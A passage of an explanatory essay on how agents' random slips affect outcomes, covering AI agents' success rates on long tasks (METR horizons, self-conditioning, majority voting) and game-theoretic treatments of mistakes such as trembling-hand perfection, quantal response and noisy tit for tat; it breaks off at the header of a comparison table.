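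Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the formula for n steps again, with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it would need tasks ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long as those it completes 50 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent, the tasks would have to be about one seventieth as long. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

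The best agent in the data Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322 given the noise in the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that first described these tests, found that 80 per cent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

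A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, departed much further from the prediction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

The gap doesn't prove that the failure rate changes during a task, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. To use invented figures, suppose the agent's half-life is ten hours on 70 per cent of tasks and 21 minutes on the other 30 per cent. It would then complete 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR's curve predicts for Opus 4.5, even though its failure rate stayed constant throughout each task. Most of the failures on short tasks would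 come from the harder 30 per cent. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

In February 2026, however, Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6. On this curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/k), or about 0.15 for a k of 0.6. A ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48, but the estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to the small amount of data on any one model.

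In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as tasks whose failure rates fall. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. If the failure rate on each task is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a task exactly as often as it succeeds on one run of a task twice as long. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the agent succeeds on both runs more often than this, the failure rate rises during the task.

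Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original set of tasks, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested that the rate rises. In the revised set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the apparent rise could occur because longer tasks are harder for the agents per minute of human work. The evidence therefore supports Ord's earlier caution about mixed difficulty better than his later conclusion that failure rates fall.

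Reliability also drops more steeply in newer figures than a constant rate predicts. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Zhao's curves for the revised tasks imply a ratio of 0.25 or less for nine of the ten strongest models. On the original tasks, though, the curves give ratios of about 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, so the very low ratio of Opus 4.5 isn't typical.

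The squaring rule does no better on a different set of tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own figures for October 2026, when agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Squaring the first figure, the rule predicts only 21 per cent for the longer tasks. The longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in ways besides length, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce this kind of result.

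Repeated attempts at the same task give the clearest sign that difficulty varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

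An agent that fails the same task every time may lack some knowledge or ability, or the task may be faulty, but the failures aren't random slips. METR's horizons therefore measure much more than unsteady execution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the latest version of the tests goes further beyond execution by including a task in which models design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

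### Giving a model the plan and the knowledge

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to measure execution alone. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

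All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that were all correct or contained a chosen share of errors. Even after a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that the models tend to continue the pattern of their previous answers, including the mistakes.

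Larger models handled long tasks better but were still susceptible to self-conditioning. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Hiding most of the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason first. This works for a running total, where only the latest state matters, but not for tasks that depend on something the model did long ago.

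In another test, the models had to add many numbers in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one error per 10,000 steps. These results are for 2025 models, but they illustrate how small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent this rises to 693.

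The experiment shows that a correct plan and the relevant knowledge don't guarantee correct execution. However, it is not quite a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because execution here includes looking up numbers and adding them, and a model that adds wrongly arguably has a false belief about the total before it answers. The agent at the panel has no false belief about the buttons when it hits red. Sinha and colleagues do, however, separate new errors from inherited ones by counting a step as accurate if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

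### Taking a vote

If agents can't stop slipping, several of them can check one another. Suppose three agents reach for green on separate panels, and a circuit carries out whatever at least two of them press. If each errs independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them err together. The probability of this is at most

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

John von Neumann analysed this kind of remedy in 1956 in his work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. When ε is 1 per cent, the vote reduces the error rate to about 0.03 per cent and raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 97 per cent. This works because several less reliable workers can replace one more reliable worker, a substitution that Kremer's model rules out.

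However, the agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each work through all 100 steps and vote only at the end, each has a 37 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least two of them are right is only 30 per cent, so the vote is less reliable than a single agent. A majority vote helps only if each voter is right more than half the time.

Voting also helps less when the voters make the same errors. Suppose that something, such as a swapped label, misleads all three agents at once in 0.2 per cent of steps, and that each agent also errs independently in 0.8 per cent. Each agent still errs about 1 per cent of the time, but voting reduces this only to about 0.22 per cent. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 80 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if all the errors were independent. Adding more agents can't bring the error rate below 0.2 per cent. Voting removes independent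 trembles but not errors from shared false beliefs, which the sufficiency claim can already explain.

Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share errors. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, so polling more copies would not have helped with those tasks. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting with a mid-sized model, Gemma3 12B, on the running totals. At each turn, they took enough answers to match the amount of text the model would have written if it had reasoned first. Voting improved its performance only slightly, much less than reasoning did. Shared errors are one possible explanation, but the experiment didn't test for them.

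Whatever counts the votes can fail as well. If the circuit reverses the result of a yes-or-no vote with probability δ, the overall error rate is

δ + (1 − 2δ)(3ε² − 2ε³)

With δ at one in a thousand and ε at 1 per cent, the error rate per step is about 0.13 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls to 88 per cent. More voters would reduce the second term but not the first. Checking one's own work has a similar limit. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each new addition, some of the Qwen3 models made arithmetic errors while checking. If a task ends with one button press, the error rate can't be lower than the chance that whatever presses the button slips, however many checkers or vote-counters are added.

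## What changes when other players may slip?

An agent that deals with other people has to consider their slips as well as its own. This complicates its decision, because what the others choose depends on what they expect it to do. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way.

The central concept of game theory is the Nash equilibrium. A strategy specifies a player's move in every situation that could arise in the game. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one, although players may have to choose some moves at random. Van Damme (2002) argues in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a theory that advises every player how to play must recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knew the theory would have a reason to ignore its advice.

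### Threats that nobody tests

Some Nash equilibria depend on plans that would be foolish to carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 300. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, which gives the entrant 40 and the monopolist 50, or start a price war, which gives the entrant −10 and the monopolist 0.

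In one equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the monopolist plans a price war. The entrant would lose 10 by entering, so it has no reason to change its strategy. The monopolist has no reason to change either, because it never has to carry out its plan. But if the entrant did come in, the monopolist would give up the 50 it could get by sharing the market if it started a price war.

Now suppose the entrant intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The monopolist expects 300(1 − ε) if it plans a price war and 300(1 − ε) + 50ε if it plans to share. Sharing is the better plan for any ε above zero, so the monopolist should drop its threat. Knowing this, the entrant should enter.

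In 1965, Selten had already proposed a way to exclude this equilibrium without assuming that players slip. The players' strategies should form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that one could play as a separate game. The monopolist's decision after entry is a subgame, and a price war is not the best choice there. In the 1975 paper, Selten calls this condition subgame perfection but admits that it doesn't remove all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game.

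Hillas and Kohlberg, in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, reproduce his example of a game with three players, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann passes the move to either Ben or Cara. If Ben gets it, he can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or pass the move to Cara. Cara goes up or down without knowing who passed her the move. The payoffs to Ann, Ben and Cara, in that order, are:

| Cara gets the move from | Cara goes up | Cara goes down |
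|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one equilibrium, Ann passes the move to Cara, Cara goes down, and Ben plans to end the game if he ever gets the move. Ann gets 3 and the others get 2. Ben's plan is bad because he would get 4 instead of 1 by passing the move to Cara, but he never gets the move, so the plan doesn't lower his payoff. If Ann expected him to choose sensibly, she would pass him the move and get 4. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude this equilibrium because Cara can't tell whether the move came from Ben or from Ann, so Ben's decision doesn't start a separate game.

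If Ann sometimes passes the move to Ben by mistake, he should pass it on, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

### The trembling-hand test

Selten's 1975 test applies this idea to every move. It starts with a perturbed game, a copy of the original in which players may make mistakes. If player i intends the strategy sᵢ, the player actually performs a mixture:

(1 − εᵢ) · sᵢ + εᵢ · σᵢ

Here εᵢ is the probability that player i makes a mistake, and σᵢ gives the probability of each move when that happens. Every move must have some chance of occurring by mistake, and the players' mistakes are independent. The mixture is an error distribution like err(a′ | a), except that the mistaken move doesn't depend on the intended one.

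Play can now reach every part of the game, so a bad plan for any part always lowers the player's expected payoff. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended strategy is the best reply to what the others will do, including their slips. A combination of strategies is a perfect equilibrium of the original game if equilibria of a series of perturbed games approach it as the probabilities of a mistake shrink towards zero. This has to hold for only one pattern of mistakes, not for all of them.

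If a player moves more than once, Selten imagines a separate agent making each decision. These agents have the same payoffs but can't control one another, and each may slip independently. He proves that every finite game with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they knew or did, has at least one perfect equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

The following game shows how the test works. One player chooses Up or Down while the other chooses Left or Right, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

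| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria: Up-Left, which gives each player 1, and Down-Right, which gives each player 2. Suppose the players intend Down-Right, but the column player slips to Left with probability ε. The row player's choices are then worth:

Up: (1 − ε) · 2 + ε · 1 = 2 − ε

Down: (1 − ε) · 2 + ε · 0 = 2 − 2ε

Up is better for any ε above zero, so Down-Right is not a perfect equilibrium. In Up-Left, the column player intends to play Left but slips to Right with probability ε. Up is then worth 1 + ε and Down is worth 2ε, so the row player should stay with Up. The game is symmetric, so the column player should likewise stay with Left, and Up-Left is the only perfect equilibrium.

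The test therefore rejects the equilibrium that both players prefer. If each player slips one time in a hundred, each averages about 1.98 points when they intend Down-Right and about 1.00 when they intend Up-Left. The row player gains only about a hundredth of a point by switching from Down to Up as a precaution, but the switch reduces the column player's payoff from 2 to 0 whenever that player chooses Right. Foresight can therefore make everyone worse off in a game, whereas at the control panel it could only reduce the loss from a tremble. This happens because each player's precautions change what is best for the others.

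Selten's three-player game has a similar result. In the equilibria that survive, Ann passes the move to Ben and he ends the game. Each player gets 1, which is less than they would get in the equilibrium that was ruled out. In an example from Rasmusen, the player who takes the precaution loses nothing. Smith can stay out or let Jones choose between two moves. Staying out gives Smith the same payoff as the move Jones prefers, so if there is even a tiny chance that Jones will make the other move by mistake, Smith should stay out. Only Jones loses from this, though he would probably have chosen correctly.

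### Why the trembles vanish

Selten writes that "there cannot be any mistakes if the players are absolutely rational" (quoted in van Damme, 1991, *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*). But he thinks a satisfactory theory shouldn't completely exclude mistakes, so he treats complete rationality as "a limiting case of incomplete rationality". In his account, players who slip suffer from momentary insanity, and some unspecified psychological mechanism picks their move.

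On this view, a slip is itself a failure of rationality, so a fully rational agent never slips. The act reading of the sufficiency claim would then hold for every such agent. But this makes never slipping part of the definition of rationality, and doesn't show that correct values and beliefs prevent slips.

The vanishing trembles test which choices remain best when mistakes are extremely rare. They don't measure how much harm mistakes do, because in the limit nobody makes any. At the panel, reaching for green passes because it is best when slips are rare, but it is the wrong choice for an agent that hits red 5 per cent of the time. Down-Right fails even if the players slip once in a billion moves, although switching to Up would then gain only about a billionth of a point.

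Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, describes a game in which you can take a guaranteed sum of money or let a stranger choose. The stranger can give you $1 million and get $1, or leave you both with nothing. If mistakes are vanishingly rare, you should turn down any sum below $1 million. When Rosenthal asked people how much they would accept, they always named a smaller sum, even after he told them that the stranger was very sensible. They may have disliked risk, but allowing for mistakes would also lower the sum. If the stranger errs once in a hundred times, letting them choose is worth $990,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average should take any larger sum.

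### Should costly mistakes be rarer?

Selten allows any pattern of mistakes, and this can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose we give both players in the two-by-two game a red button. Pressing it costs the presser 20, whatever the other player does. It also costs the other player 10 if they chose Up or Left, but nothing if they chose Down or Right. The row player's payoffs are now:

| | Left | Right | Red |
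|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Down | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The column player's payoffs mirror these. Nobody would press red on purpose, but the chance of pressing it by mistake can change which equilibria are perfect. Suppose the column player intends Right but slips to Left and to red with probability δ each. Compared with Down, Up gains the row player an expected δ from slips to Left but loses an expected 10δ from slips to red, so Down is now better by 9δ. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so Down-Right is a perfect equilibrium.

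Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, proposed in 1978, excludes such cases by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one move is a worse reply than another, its probability can be at most ε times that of the better one, and ε again shrinks to zero. For the column player, red is worse than Left, so if slips to Left have probability δ, slips to red have probability at most εδ. Up is better than Down by at least δ − 10εδ, which is positive once ε is below one tenth, so Down-Right is ruled out again. Van Damme notes that a proper equilibrium always exists and is always perfect.

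Myerson argues that players try harder to prevent more serious mistakes. This is partly true of slips, since people can slow down when more is at stake. But many slips depend on what is nearby or familiar. The red button is the worst one to press on the panel, and it is next to the green one. If Mehserle did slip, he made the worst mistake available because he had practised that draw most often.

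The condition also requires a worse mistake to be rarer by the same factor whether it costs an extra cent or an extra million dollars. Proper equilibrium is therefore useful for excluding implausible threats, but it is a poor description of how players make mistakes.

### Should players allow for their own future slips?

Because Selten treats each decision as belonging to a separate agent, a player who moves twice has to allow for a slip at her own second move. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a simple case in which this seems right. A player can take a payoff of 1 now, or go on to a second decision between 1 and 0. If she might slip there, she should take the 1 now.

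In another of their examples, which makes the same assumption, a player can choose between payoffs of 1 and 0 herself, or let another player choose for both of them. She is sure to get 1 if she chooses for herself and doesn't slip, so handing over the choice gains her nothing and exposes her to the other player's mistakes. But handing it over can be part of a perfect equilibrium, because Selten's definition allows her to think that she is more likely to slip than the other player is.

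Jean-François Mertens constructed a voting game in which the conflict is unavoidable. As Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, two players agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider. The right decision gives both players 10, while the wrong one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

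A player who is sure of deciding correctly can never lose by voting for themselves, and gains if the other player might decide wrongly. But one of the two must be at least as likely to slip as the other, and if that player allows for their own slips, they do better to vote for the other person. Every perfect equilibrium therefore includes at least one player who votes for the other, although this would be a mistake for a player who was sure of deciding correctly.

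In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), players allow for everyone's slips except their own future ones. Mertens considered it "far superior" to perfect equilibrium. But it permits the player in the first example to put off taking the 1. Blume and Meier find this odd, since she gains nothing by waiting and might make a mistake later.

Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than slips by others. Their definition uses one set of error probabilities for the other players and another for the player's own later moves, and shrinks the player's own to zero first, then the others'. Under this definition, the player in the first example takes the 1 immediately, and the player in the second chooses for herself. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall.

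As an account of actual slips, the compromise requires each player to believe that the other is far more likely to slip, and they can't both be right. If they have the same evidence about how likely each of them is to slip, at least one of them has a belief that the evidence doesn't support. The assumption makes more sense on another interpretation that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, in which the trembles represent some uncertainty about what the other players will do, because people usually know their own plans better than they know anyone else's.

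The choice between these definitions matters only in special cases, because the perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs. The examples depend on exact ties, such as 1 now against 1 later. Blume and Meier say they don't mean to change how people apply game theory. If the error rates are known and don't vanish, the player should count all slips at their actual rates, including her own, and hand over the choice only if the other player is less likely to get it wrong.

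### Is a surprising move a slip or a warning?

If slips are independent, one slip doesn't make another more likely. Under Selten's test, players therefore assume that someone who has just made an irrational move will probably play well from then on. Rosenthal doubts that players should reason like this.

Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the issue with a game. Ann can end the game at once, which gives both players 3, or pass the move to Ben. Ben can then end the game with 1 each or pass the move back to Ann, who chooses between 2 each and 0 each. Ann should end the game at once, because she can't get more than 2 by continuing. Suppose she passes anyway. If this was a slip, Ben should pass the move back, since she will almost certainly choose 2 each. But he might take it as evidence that she isn't rational, or that she doesn't want what he thought she wanted.

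The right answer depends on how common slips are compared with strange opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that one player in 500 is hostile and wants both players to get as little as possible, and that the rest slip once in 1,000 moves. A hostile Ann always passes the move, so the probability that Ann is hostile and passes is 0.002, while the probability that she is an ordinary player who slips is 0.998 · 0.001, or about 0.001. After the surprising move, Ben should be about two thirds sure that she is hostile. Passing back would get him only about 0.67 on average, so he should end the game and take 1.

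If ordinary players slip once in 100 moves instead, the probability that Ann is hostile falls to about 17 per cent, and passing the move back is worth about 1.65. So the clumsier people generally are, the more readily Ben should forgive a surprising move. (In repeated games, mistaking a slip for hostility can also provoke retaliation.)

These calculations assume that Ben can put a number on the chance that Ann is hostile. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* disputes this, arguing that a rational player faces genuine uncertainty after an opponent's irrational move. Its solution assumes that rational players are completely averse to such uncertainty. Such a player would take the certain 1 in this game.

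Hillas and Kohlberg reply that what happens after an irrational move doesn't matter, because a rational player won't make one. Ann should end the game at once whatever Ben would do. But they accept that this reply is less convincing in games where a move is irrational only because of what would happen next. In the monopolist's market, for example, entering is a bad idea only if it would start a price war, so we can't tell whether entering is rational without knowing how the monopolist would respond.

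One can also model a slip as replacing a player's whole plan, not just a single move, so that one wrong move may make another more likely. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, shows that such slips are closely related to suspicion about the opponent. Unless the payoffs are special, the equilibria that survive slips in whole plans are the same ones that one can approximate using games with slightly different payoffs and a small chance that a player follows some fixed pattern of behaviour.

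Van Damme reports that doubts about payoffs can justify even more equilibria. If one player may know something about another's payoffs that the other doesn't, a suitable account of that uncertainty can justify any Nash equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, including those that depend on empty threats. Van Damme concludes that refining a game's equilibria may not be appropriate at all if the model leaves out such possibilities. The trembling-hand test is therefore most convincing when the players know the game well and have good reason to think that deviations are independent slips.

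### Errors that don't vanish

Rosenthal proposes treating the other players much like any other source of uncertainty. Each player estimates how likely every later move is, including mistakes, and works backwards from the end of the game to find the best choice now.

He illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Whoever has the last move does better by stopping. If the other player expects this, they should stop one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player stops immediately. Rosenthal then supposes that players choose the better of two moves with probability

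min(1, 0.5 + 0.4D)

where D is the difference in value between the moves. At the last move, stopping is better by 1, so the player continues by mistake with probability 0.1. This makes it less costly to continue at the move before, where stopping is worth 8 and continuing 7.3, and the probability of continuing rises to 0.22. One move earlier, it is about 0.36. Before we get back to the start, continuing becomes the better choice, and the players continue with certainty. A 10 per cent error at the end therefore reverses the best choice at the beginning.

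Rosenthal thinks this may explain why threats sometimes work. In Selten's chain-store paradox, a chain with branches in 20 towns faces one possible competitor in each town, one after another. A competitor gets 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if the chain cooperates, and 0 by entering if it fights. The chain gets 5, 2 and 0 respectively. It has no reason to fight in the last town, so the last competitor should enter. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. But if the last competitor thinks the chain might fight anyway, entering becomes less attractive. This gives the chain more to gain from fighting in the second-to-last town, and the effect can grow until most of the earlier competitors stay out.

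Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed a general theory of such errors in 1995, which they called quantal response equilibrium. In its most common version, the logit form, a player chooses move a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ · EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · EU(b))

The sum runs over all the player's moves b, and the expected utilities take into account how often the other players err. The parameter λ measures how strongly players respond to differences in value. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they make the best choice more reliably. Errors that lose more expected utility are rarer, as Myerson thought they should be, but the size of the loss now affects how rare they are. In equilibrium, the players' expectations about one another's error rates are correct.

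In the original two-by-two game, Up is better than Down by exactly the probability that the other player chooses Left. Both players therefore choose Up or Left with the same probability p, which satisfies p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λp)). Solving this for several values of λ gives:

| λ | Chance of Up or Left | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 66% | 1.12 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.02 |
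| 5 | 99% | 1.00 |

As the players become more accurate, they get closer to Up-Left, as Selten's test predicts. But they also earn less, because each player's errors benefit the other. An agent on its own, by contrast, can't gain from choosing less accurately.

### The traveller's dilemma

In a 1999 experiment, Monica Capra and colleagues tested how well a theory of this kind predicts real choices in the traveller's dilemma, a game invented by the economist Kaushik Basu. Two players each claimed an amount between 80 and 200 cents. Both received the lower amount, but the player who claimed it also got a reward of R cents and the other paid a penalty of R cents. If the claims were equal, each player received that amount.

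If both players claim 200 and R is 5, either can do better by claiming 199, which pays 199 + 5 = 204. The other player should then claim 198, and so on down to 80. For any reward and penalty R above one cent, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80.

R had a large effect on people's claims. Participants played repeatedly, and by the last rounds their average claim was about 195 cents when R was 5 and 186 when it was 10. When R was 50 or 80, the averages were about 85 and 81, close to the Nash equilibrium. Intermediate values of R led to intermediate claims.

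The logit model predicts this general pattern, because R determines how much an error costs. If everyone else claims 80, someone who claims 200 gets 75 cents instead of 80 when R is 5, but nothing when R is 80. But random errors alone can't explain an average of 195, since claims picked at random between 80 and 200 would average 140. Players must also have responded to what they expected the others to claim. Against someone who claims at random, the best claim is about 200 − 2R, or 80 if that is higher. When R is 80, the best claim is therefore 80, but when R is 5 it is about 190, so even a player who makes no errors should claim far more than 80.

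An agent with correct beliefs about the other players therefore often shouldn't play its part of a Nash equilibrium. If R is 5 and the other player will claim 195, claiming 80 earns 85 cents, while claiming 194 earns 199. The agent needs to know how people actually choose, including how often they err.

But the experiment doesn't show that people's hands slipped. Someone who claims 195 rather than 80 does so on purpose. They may have reasoned only a few steps ahead, hoped that the other player would cooperate, or correctly predicted that the other player would claim a high amount. The logit model treats any departure from the best reply as noise, whatever caused it. The same problem arises when a person chooses between gambles without an opponent.

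## Can occasional slips destroy cooperation?

When two people play the same game repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move, so one slip can affect many later rounds. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, Ann and Ben choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

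Tit for tat is a simple strategy for this game. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament among 14 strategies by game theorists, and tit for tat won. If Ann and Ben both use it and never slip, they cooperate in every round.

Now suppose Ann means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by mistake, and nobody slips after that:

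| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Ben copies Ann's defection in round 3, Ann copies his in round 4, and so on. Each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Only another slip can end this pattern. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. But if the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting and get 1 point each per round until somebody slips again.

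### Rarer slips only delay the loss

Suppose that each intended move flips to the opposite one with probability ε, independently of all the others. Ann's move in round t copies Ben's move in the round before, which copied Ann's in the round before that, and so on back to round 1, when both players intended to cooperate. Ann therefore cooperates in round t if the number of slips along this chain of t moves is even. The probability of this is

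½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ

The same formula applies to Ben. His move in round t traces back through a chain that shares no moves with Ann's, so the two players' moves in each round are independent. If ε is strictly between 0 and 1, (1 − 2ε)ᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows, so in the long run each player cooperates half the time and the four possible outcomes are equally frequent. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

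The error rate affects only how soon this happens. If we write x for (1 − 2ε)ᵗ, each player's expected payoff in round t is 2.25 + x − x²/4, which gives:

| Round | One slip in 100 moves | One slip in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If slips are ten times rarer, the loss takes about ten times as long to develop. Rare slips therefore do little harm in a short game, but in a game that never ends they eventually reduce each player's score by 0.75 points per round, however rare they are. In Selten's perfect equilibrium, by contrast, the loss from trembles shrinks to zero as they become rarer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

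### Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. He argues that a player can do this without being exploited. In generous tit for tat, a player always cooperates after the other cooperates, and sometimes after the other defects.

To see how much generosity is safe, suppose Ben forgives a share g of Ann's defections, and slips are rare. If Ann deliberately defects once and then cooperates again, she gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. Ben retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, which gives her 0 instead of 3, so she loses 3(1 − g) points on average. She doesn't come out ahead as long as this loss is at least 2, which means that g can be at most one third. Ann could also defect every time, for an average of 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g, but this is less than the 3 she gets when both cooperate unless g is at least one half. So Ben can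 safely forgive up to a third of her defections.

If both players are this generous, each defection has a two-thirds chance of provoking another, so one slip leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) mention a simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, published in 1992, in which generous tit for tat emerged as the successful strategy in a noisy environment.

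In contrite tit for tat, a player who slips accepts the punishment. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes the strategy in terms of each player's "standing". Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified only if the player is in good standing and the other is not, and this is also the only situation in which a contrite player means to defect. Ann's slip in round 2 puts her in bad standing, so she cooperates in round 3 while Ben defects. Ben keeps his good standing because his defection is justified, and Ann regains hers by cooperating, so both cooperate in round 4.

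Ben doesn't need to know whether Ann slipped. If she had defected on purpose and then accepted the punishment, she would have got 5 + 0 points over the two rounds instead of 3 + 3, so she would have gained nothing by pretending it was a slip.

The third repair is win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. A player who got 5 or 3 points repeats the last move, and one who got 1 or 0 switches. Ann gets 5 points from her slip, so she defects again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, so both switch, and they are cooperating again by round 4.

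In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that this strategy was unexpectedly successful in simulated evolution with mutation and selection. It corrects mistakes and also exploits players who always cooperate. If Ann defects against such a player by mistake, she gets 5 points, so she keeps defecting. This keeps unconditional cooperators, whom defectors could easily exploit, from spreading through the population.

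The table compares the strategies when both players slip on 1 per cent of their moves. The last column gives the average payoff against each strategy for a player who always means to defect.

| Strategy | Points one slip costs the pair | Average payoff if both use it | Payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
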